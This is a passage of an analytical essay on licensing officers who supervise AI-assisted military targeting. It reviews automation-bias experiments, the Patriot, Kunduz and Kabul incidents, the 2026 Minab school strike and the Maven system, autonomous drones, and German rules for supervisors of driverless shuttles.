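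However, the participants had little chance to do better. Nobody told them after a trial who had been right, so they could only guess how reliable the robot was, and the online group rated it as more capable than themselves. It is reasonable for people to change their minds when they are unsure of what they saw and believe their adviser sees better. The participants' only clue to the robot's reliability was that it disagreed with them on six of the 12 trials. A perfect adviser would have disagreed with a typical student on three or four, and few people would notice the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people defer to a machine when they don't know its error rate, but weaker evidence about an officer who has seen the software's record. As Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge, the task did not resemble real targeting, and they did not select participants for military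 expertise.

### A little knowledge of AI

A licensing course would probably teach people something about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a survey experiment to study how such knowledge relates to trust, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been tested extensively, others that testing was still under way.

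People with the least background in AI changed their answers to match the AI's about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. When people were grouped only by familiarity, meaning having heard or read about AI, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 per cent, from least to most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

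If a course had the same effect, an introductory lecture might leave an officer more trusting. But the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. The fall at the top of the scale also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. And the main measure was how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it included changes that people were right to make.

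### Cadets with the same advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the aircraft experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had been to university. The paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets had no credential in supervising AI, but all of them are taught something about AI and its responsible use, and they also study the law of armed conflict.

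In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* estimates rates of 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public when counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong and adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task. Of the results, this one most strongly supports the idea that military education improves oversight.

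The paper doesn't show whether the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad or just more stubborn. They changed their answers about half as often as the public, which would tend to make them follow less bad advice whether or not they recognised it as bad. If they were just stubborn, they should also have rejected more good advice, but the reported rates are almost equal, at 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These rates are hard to interpret, however. The paper describes them as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the 516 rounds it counts for the cadets are close to the number you would expect if it had included every easier round with AI advice. If it did, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may have agreed with it from the start.

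The one better sign of discernment is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing as for one still in testing, while the matched members of the public barely distinguished between the two. This comparison can't establish that training made the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. In practice rounds, they identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets identified 77 per cent.

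Cadets seem easier to sway when the question has no agreed answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets spent three months in command simulations with either a robot or a human adviser. Each cadet then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot and the human had almost identical influence. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have reconsidered only because they were asked again. But if the pattern holds in a targeting cell, an officer's judgement of proportionality may partly depend on the last recommendation she read.

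No published experiment up to 2026 appears to have measured how well serving officers catch wrong targets proposed by AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* recommends testing sergeants and more senior officers next, because their age and experience could make them either more or less prone to bias.

### Professionals who already hold credentials

Doctors must train for years and hold a licence, so they are a better test of whether credentials protect against a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

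| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were correct, the most experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the least experienced. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still made mistakes in more than half the cases. An examination that used only cases where the software was right would have made all three groups look almost equally good. The results show that a person with a medical qualification and years of practice can still be very susceptible to a confident wrong answer. They don't show how often radiologists miss errors at work, because the suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than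 a hospital would tolerate.

Another medical experiment shows that people can be prone to automation bias and still do better with the machine than without it. Wang and colleagues (2023) had forty clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the study's finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. But the AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. In 100 diagnoses, then, they made about 13 errors without it and fewer than four with it, of which automation bias explained fewer than two. The bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise. The AI prevented many more errors than it caused, but the clinicians did not reliably catch its mistakes.

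Legal training doesn't guarantee good overrides either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) evaluated an American judge's bail decisions with and without recommendations from a risk-scoring tool. The recommendations made no significant difference to how often the judge decided wrongly, and the judge did not reliably override the right ones. The hard part of these decisions was predicting what a defendant would do, and legal knowledge helps little with that, even though a judge has far more of it than any course for supervisors could teach.

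The largest study of professionals, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, is by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Nearly all had been to university and 44 per cent had more than five years' experience, though the study doesn't report whether they held professional credentials. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. Some got no AI advice, some got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

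The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the generic system's advice as the fair system's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian applicants.

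The result reflects more than a failure to notice errors. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic system predicted performance with about 92 per cent accuracy, against 85 for the fair one. Some may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it for the money. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In signal detection terms, nobody had settled what counted as a wrong recommendation. A licence could help by setting out when a supervisor must object, but it would do less about the incentive, which in a targeting cell is the pressure to approve.

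### The Patriot crews

The clearest weapons case involves crews who had completed their training. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and uses software to classify them as aircraft or types of missile. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the software in one battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot equipment displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battery launched interceptors at it, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

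A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the battery lacked communications that would have given it a wider picture. The board considered the Patriot crew fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats, not on the particular threats in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe the two losses as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the organisation's habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

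The crews had prepared for a sky full of enemy missiles, but most of what flew over them was friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that had learned to treat each warning as genuine would then be wrong about nearly a third of them.

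John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied how the crews had performed and returned to the subject in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed the Army for automating the crew's work without considering what was left for people to do. Operators mainly had to watch a machine that was nearly always right and step in when it wasn't, which people do poorly over long periods. He also criticised training that consisted largely of routine drills. A crew could become very quick at the correct steps without learning to ask whether the track on the screen made sense. Hawley thought this judgement took much longer to develop than the Army allowed, and in 2017 he still considered its training inadequate.

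A LOAC licence would not have saved the three airmen, because the crews knew whom they could lawfully attack but were wrong about what was in the sky. An ordinary certificate of competence would not have helped either, because the crews were already competent by the Army's own standard. They lacked practice at recognising the machine's mistakes. The case is limited as evidence because we know about the false tracks that crews fired on but not about any that other crews correctly ignored, so we can't work out how often crews caught the machine's mistakes.

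Teaching crews to distrust the machine would also be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Reluctance to fire would have helped, but distrust of automation would have made things worse. This is a point in favour of LOAC training, which teaches people to be more careful about attacking rather than more sceptical of computers.

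### Practice with planted errors

Rare errors are easy to miss, and better software makes them rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of them. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. Later experiments by the same group (2007) traced this to a greater readiness to answer "nothing there"; people's ability to distinguish targets from clutter had not changed. Several attempts to correct this failed, but it helped to interrupt the task with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. They remained less inclined to answer "nothing there" when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

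Better software can be safer overall even if the officer supervising it catches a smaller share of its mistakes. If an improvement cuts the wrong targets from 100 in 1,000 to ten, and the share she catches falls from 60 to 40 per cent because she has stopped expecting errors, six wrong targets get through instead of 40.

Airports use threat image projection to keep screeners alert. Software inserts the image of a knife or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who stops the bag learns that the threat was artificial, and one who lets it through learns that he missed it. The airport also gets a running record of each screener's hit rate. A targeting cell could test its reviewers the same way by inserting proposals that analysts know to be wrong, provided that a separate safeguard kept anyone from carrying out a strike that a reviewer approved by mistake.

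Practice can also raise sensitivity. Jason McCarley and colleagues (2004) gave volunteers five sessions of searching for knives in X-rays of cluttered bags, and they became faster and more sensitive. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife when they looked at one, but had not learned to search the bags more effectively. Their performance fell when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives. An officer who has practised on ambulances that the software mistook for troop carriers may therefore gain little skill at spotting a school that it mistook for a barracks.

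Letting people see a machine fail during training works better than warning them that it might. In an experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008), 24 people ran a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, although they still did not check everything. *Check the box!* (2023) found that how thoroughly people verified an AI system's output in a hiring task affected the quality of their decisions, so the extra checking is probably useful.

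Teaching people about automation bias has some effect by itself. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that such training reduced errors of commission in a simulated cockpit, in which people followed a wrong instruction from the automation. It did not reduce errors of omission, in which they missed a problem because the automation had not raised an alert. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. An officer in a targeting cell might approve a building that the software has wrongly labeled a weapons store, or fail to notice a clinic next door because the software has no record of it. Training on automation bias might make the first mistake less likely without reducing the second. The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission.

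When people see the AI's recommendation may also matter. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see it, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI among people planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone experiments chose an answer before they heard the robot's, and most of them abandoned their own when the two differed. Deciding first is therefore unlikely to be enough for someone who doesn't know how often the machine is wrong.

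The evidence for most other remedies is thinner. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of existing reviews, found that they mostly recommend measures such as training, AI literacy and explainable systems without assessing how well they work. An armed force could gather its own evidence using the design of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), in which nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI gave a false alarm on half the scans. Testing an officer this way would show which mistakes she makes with the software but not alone, and repeating the test after a course would show whether the course changed her sensitivity or only her criterion.

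### How long the practice lasts

Most of these experiments tested people soon after they had practised, so they don't show how much skill would remain a year later. Research on other skills suggests that much of it would fade. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined the results of many studies in which people learned a task and then stopped doing it. Performance fell further as the gap grew, and after more than a year it was over a standard deviation lower. It fell more on mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than on physical ones, and a supervisor's work is almost entirely mental.

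The officer may approve targets every day, but approving valid targets doesn't give her practice in catching errors, and she seldom learns which of her approvals were wrong. A year of uneventful shifts may therefore be closer to a year without practice in catching errors than to a year of experience.

This makes the attack controllers' system a better model than an examination every few years. Controllers have to carry out a set number of attacks every six months to stay qualified. An armed force could similarly require an officer to judge a set number of planted errors each month and tell her the results. The right interval is unknown, and the force would have to find it by tracking when hit rates start to fall. After a software update, the officer would also need examples of the new version's mistakes, even if her licence had years left.

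## Time, information and authority in real targeting

An officer who regularly practises spotting planted errors, knows the law of armed conflict and wants to do the job well can still approve a strike on a family's house. She may have had 20 seconds to review the target, or everything on her screen may have come from a single mistaken record. She may also have seen the mistake but had no way to stop the missile. The force that employs her, not her licence, determines her time, her information and her power to refuse.

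### A thousand proposals a day

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, reviewing them at 20 seconds each takes about 5.6 person-hours, which one officer could manage in a shift. At 30 minutes each, it takes 500 person-hours. The table is based on officers who can do six hours of careful reviewing in a shift and work 220 days a year, with results rounded up to whole people.

| Time per proposal | Person-hours a day | Officers on duty | Licence holders needed all year |
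|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 14 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 84 | 140 |

Thirty minutes is roughly enough time to watch some recent video, compare it with an older satellite image and telephone an analyst, though no rule sets it as the standard. For a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day, 140 licence holders is not many. Their reviews would not slow the campaign much either, because 84 officers work in parallel and each target waits only half an hour. That delay is too long if the target is a rocket launcher about to drive away, but it hardly matters for a headquarters that will be in the same place next week.

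Requiring two officers to review each target separately would double the number of officers needed from 140 to 280. If 68 of every 100 applicants passed the examination, as in the earlier example, the force would have to examine about 206 people to license 140.

However, a rule that only licence holders may approve targets wouldn't require a force to train 140 of them. A force with ten on duty would have 60 person-hours for the 1,000 proposals and could comply by spending 3.6 minutes on each. To guarantee half-hour reviews, the rule would also have to cap each officer at 12 proposals a shift and specify what happens to proposals above the cap.

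A commander could also give difficult targets more time. Five minutes for each of 900 routine targets and two hours for each of 100 difficult ones comes to 275 person-hours, or 46 officers on duty. This is sensible, but someone has to sort the targets first, and a school that the database lists as a naval base could easily end up among the routine ones.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The figure of 20 seconds comes from *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article about Gaza by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, since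 the groups' armed wings had no women.

According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Checking the target's sex would catch some of those errors, such as a woman using a fighter's old telephone, but would miss a man who had the same telephone or shared a fighter's name. Reviewing all 37,000 people would take 18,500 person-hours at half an hour each, compared with about 206 at 20 seconds each.

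The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own orders. The Cipher Brief, in an opinion piece on Ukraine, treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as something observers have already seen. This overstates the evidence, which is anonymous testimony that the military disputes. A computer would normally record how long each file stayed open and which sources the analyst consulted, so an inspector with access to those records could find out whether the independent examination took place.

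### Kunduz and Kabul

People can make the same kind of mistake without AI, even when they have much more time. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government intelligence building that the Taliban had seized.

US Central Command (Centcom), which then ran American operations in Afghanistan, published its investigation in 2016. The crew had taken off more than an hour early to help troops under attack, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. Equipment on the aircraft then failed, so nobody could send them the list or see their video. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, their sensors pointed at an empty field, because the aircraft had moved away from its usual orbit after a suspected missile launch.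 They looked nearby for a building that matched the description and found the hospital. An attack controller on the ground, whose job requires the qualification described earlier, could not see the hospital and confirmed the target from the description.

About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters had the list with the hospital on it, but nobody there checked the coordinates against it in time. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes after the firing began, and commanders took another 17 minutes to understand what had happened. By then the aircraft had stopped firing.

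Better legal judgement might still have helped. The crew saw no hostile activity at the building, and LOAC requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Centcom found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and LOAC. It disciplined 16 people but did not consider the attack a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. An officer who took the duty to verify seriously could have held fire because of the mismatch. But she would have had no map showing the hospital, and she would have been refusing help to soldiers who said they needed it.

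The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 shows that a team can have hours to watch a target and still misidentify it. Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the airport, a drone team spent about eight hours following a white Toyota that they believed belonged to another bomber. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for an attack. The missile killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children.

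Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn. He found no violation of the law of war, and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The team missed a child who was visible in the video at the house two minutes before the launch. Said recommended giving someone in the strike team the job of challenging its conclusions. More hours of the same video would probably not have helped, because the team had already decided what it was watching. It needed someone who was still undecided and had the authority to delay the strike.

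The Biden administration built up Pentagon teams to reduce civilian harm, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. By the start of the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

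### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Centcom claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

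Officers planned the opening strikes beforehand, though. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* describes more than 1,000 potential targets going through assessment and approval in a matter of days. If this took three days, reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would have required 167 person-hours a day, or about 28 officers each working six hours a day on reviews.

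The United States chose when this operation would begin. In The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, thinks the haste is harder to excuse for targets like these than for targets that appear while a force is responding to an attack and has no time to plan.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg anonymously that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. The database entry went into the Maven Smart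 System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Reports differ about what reviewers could see. The Free Press Journal cites an earlier New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018 that show the pitch and the markings, unless the officials' images were older than reported or too poor to show such details.

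Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed the target and had the chance to catch the mistake, but according to the officials, they remained highly confident throughout that it was a military site. American military lawyers are licensed to practise law, so the reviewers apparently included people who knew far more LOAC than a supervisor's course would teach. They all knew without a course that a school is protected, but they needed to know that the target was a school.

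Extra reviewers add little protection if they all rely on one record. Six people who each had an even chance of noticing the error, and who worked from separate evidence, would all miss it once in 64 times. But if all six relied on the same wrong entry, and nothing else on their screens contradicted it, the sixth would be hardly more likely to notice the error than the first. A licensing rule that added a seventh signature would not fix this problem. An officer with permission to search the system that held the 2019 note might have found the error in a few minutes.

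The civilian-harm team might have supplied that outside view, since it maps where civilians live and looks for safer ways to strike. No member of the team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, but the rules did not require them. The Los Angeles Times account leaves open whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

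### What part AI played

Maven's role is much less clear than the old record's. The officials said that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but why they expected this is unknown. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

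Nobody outside the investigation knows how long any reviewer spent on the school, what the screen showed, or whether Maven's AI ranked the school as a target or passed on an entry that a person had already put on a list. Maven reportedly cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, but the legal review of a particular building may have taken longer. On 12 March more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation.

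The school was wrongly classified before Maven became part of the process, and a slower process using the same database could have produced the same strike. The available evidence doesn't support the claim that an AI system decided to bomb the school, but AI may have contributed by letting planners handle so many targets so quickly and by giving them the impression that the data had already been checked.

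The only public official findings come from the United Nations. On 17 September its fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site without verifying it adequately, and had known of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. This seems to conflict with the Pentagon officials' account that reviewers were confident the site was military. The two accounts could both be true if the reviewers trusted the record and more senior people knew how old the intelligence was. Better information would have helped the reviewers, but not commanders who knew the risk and accepted it.

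The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the investigation report until after the elections, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Until it does, a licensing authority has no reliable account of which reviewer could have stopped the strike, or what that person would have needed to know.

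### What happens if nobody objects

Nobody at Minab is known to have objected, so the case doesn't show what would have happened to an officer who did. An officer's power to refuse depends a great deal on whether she is in the loop, where doing nothing prevents a strike, or only on the loop, where doing nothing lets it go ahead.

In the earlier example, 100 of the day's 1,000 proposals are wrong, and one officer has time to examine 12. She catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones she examines. If each strike needs her approval, the other 988 wait, and she approves about one wrong strike every two days on average. If strikes go ahead unless she stops them, about 99 of the 100 wrong ones go ahead. She is equally skilled in both cases. But requiring her approval allows at most 12 strikes a day, and her commander would be under great pressure to drop the requirement.

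The April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The published quotations don't make clear what counts as an action, which could mean sending a drone for a second look or firing a missile. If it means firing, a strike could go ahead before the officer was satisfied that it was right, and she would have to find a reason to interrupt it in time.

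The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The new chapter therefore describes where targeting may go, and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. Directive 3000.09 still governs autonomous weapons.

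More automation could also give the officer better information. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would send anomalies to a person for review. These checks would give her evidence from outside the military database, and the reviewers at Minab apparently had none. But they could also encourage her to assume that a target without a warning must be sound, as some Centcom staff did with Maven.

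Britain is debating a similar change. Its 2022 policy on military AI opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". That is a reason to think the requirement could lead to more deaths in a fast war, but it isn't evidence that the machines choose targets well enough. Without the requirement, a British officer might approve a type of target and an area instead of a particular building. She could then refuse the whole mission, but might never see the building the weapon selects.

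The best argument for relaxing human approval comes from air defence. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each shot. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could let through drones that kill people on the ground. An interceptor that hits the wrong drone does little harm, but Patriot crews have killed people in aircraft they shot down by mistake.

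The same opinion piece proposes reserving individual human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions, and stating for each type of mission where people supervise and the drawbacks of that supervision. The attack on Minab would clearly qualify for individual approval. By the same reasoning, a licence for air-defence crews should test whether they can recognise when to switch the system out of automatic mode, since they will rarely have time to judge each shot.

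### Weapons that act without a link

Some weapons cannot be supervised after launch. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and software on board can then finish the attack. Homeland Security Newswire recounts a report from June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten such drones. Their developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in the product, said the drones identified and attacked targets on their own after losing the link. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

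The Russian drone that killed three people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently never had a link to an operator. Investigators found a computer chip and cameras but no antenna, and Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* also reports that it lacked the parts for remote piloting. No officer, however well trained, could have called it back after launch. A credential requirement could therefore apply only to the people who launched it and set its limits.

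The reply is that a trained operator can do much of the supervising before launch, by limiting where the weapon searches, for how long and for what. Suppose a drone looks for military lorries along a road that 60 civilian vehicles use every hour, and its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military lorry. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among n civilian vehicles is 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ. The table shows how the operator's choices change this chance. The last row assumes that she has restricted the drone to tanks, and that the software mistakes only one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank.

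| Launcher's limits | Civilian vehicles that pass | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Busy road, two hours | 120 | 45% |
| Busy road, ten minutes | 10 | 5% |
| Track with one vehicle an hour, two hours | 2 | 1% |
| Busy road, two hours, tanks only | 120 | 1% |

A person who launches a weapon and understands these large differences can prevent more harm than one who just trusts the weapon. An examiner could give candidates a map, traffic counts and an error rate, and ask them to set the limits. Examiners could check much of the answer, unlike an answer about how many civilian deaths are proportionate.

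But the calculation relies on the error rate from testing, and the enemy will try to change that rate with camouflage and decoys. Homeland Security Newswire also points out that if weapons keep learning after deployment, their behaviour can drift away from what the launcher learned. It does not claim that the drones in Ukraine do this. Even accurate limits can't account for a soldier who surrenders after launch or a school bus that breaks down on the quiet track. A shorter flight leaves less time for the scene to change, so duration may be the most useful limit a launcher has.

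If the weapon has a link that might fail, someone also has to decide beforehand what the weapon does if it loses contact. It could return, crash in an empty field or carry on and choose a target. Carrying on makes military sense against an enemy who jams every signal, since otherwise jamming would defeat every drone. But the operator may then lose the power to call off the attack just as the drone reaches the target, so she should launch only if she would accept the attack without that power. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators reportedly programmed the drone only to fly towards the area, and left its software to choose what to hit. If they knew that civilians were likely to be there and launched anyway, more training would not have saved anyone.

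## Civil rules that qualify the supervisors of automated systems

The closest civilian equivalents of a supervisor's licence are probably German rules for driverless shuttle buses and American rules for trading algorithms. In Germany, a driverless shuttle bus that loses its link must bring itself to a safe stop, whereas a drone may carry on and attack. A person in a control room then decides whether the bus can move again, and German law sets out the qualifications that person needs. American securities firms must register the people responsible for their trading algorithms. Other regulators make the organisation responsible and leave it to choose and train its own supervisors.

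Five questions help compare these regimes: whom the rule covers, what qualification those people need, who tests them, how they can lose the qualification, and whether anyone has shown that the rule makes the system safer.

### The engineer behind the driverless bus

Under Germany's road traffic act, the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle is the person who can switch off its autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Suppose a lorry is unloading in a shuttle's lane, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle stops, sends data about the scene to the control room and proposes a path around the lorry. If the supervisor approves it, the shuttle drives that path itself. She doesn't have to watch constantly when nothing is wrong.

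The detailed requirements are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a transport ministry ordinance. The supervisor must have:

- a degree or state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering;
- a completed course with the manufacturer on that vehicle;
- a driving licence for the vehicle's class;
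- a record that shows she is reliable, based on a certificate of conduct and her traffic offences. More than three penalty points rule her out, whereas an ordinary driver loses the licence at eight.

The vehicle's keeper, usually a transport company, appoints the supervisor, who receives no personal licence. When the company applies for a permit to operate in a particular area, it declares that she qualifies. The authority checks her records and grants the permit only if the staff meet the conditions. The company must report any change of staff immediately, and the authority can inspect at any time. If the supervisor no longer qualifies, the authority must revoke the permit and the vehicles have to stop, so the company has a strong reason to replace her first. But her own qualification has no expiry date, and the ordinance has no procedure for barring her from the job elsewhere.

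The manufacturer decides whether the trainee has passed the course. It knows the vehicle's weaknesses better than any public examiner would, but it also wants to sell vehicles, and a customer whose staff keep failing will buy fewer.

The supervisor may use assistants, who don't need a degree as she does. They need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade and must retrain with the manufacturer at least once a year, including on significant changes to the vehicle. Each course ends with a practical test on simulated breakdowns. Assistants with the right driving licence may release manoeuvres themselves. The ordinance doesn't require the supervisor to repeat her own course, so she may have practised less recently than her assistants. The annual test gives assistants some practice with breakdowns, but once a year is probably too seldom to maintain that skill.

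The ordinance also regulates the supervisor's working conditions. The company must provide suitable rooms and computer systems, and prove that someone can switch off autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres at all times. After a vehicle has put itself into a safe state, the supervisor must investigate why and record the result before letting it continue, so she normally can't clear a fault just by pressing a button. The manufacturer must get approval before using modifications to the vehicle, so the vehicle she trained on shouldn't change without the regulator knowing.

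The conditions for supervisors do not limit how many vehicles one person may oversee. Sterz and colleagues use a fleet of autonomous vehicles as an example of supervision so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind would wander, and an engineering degree does not prevent that.

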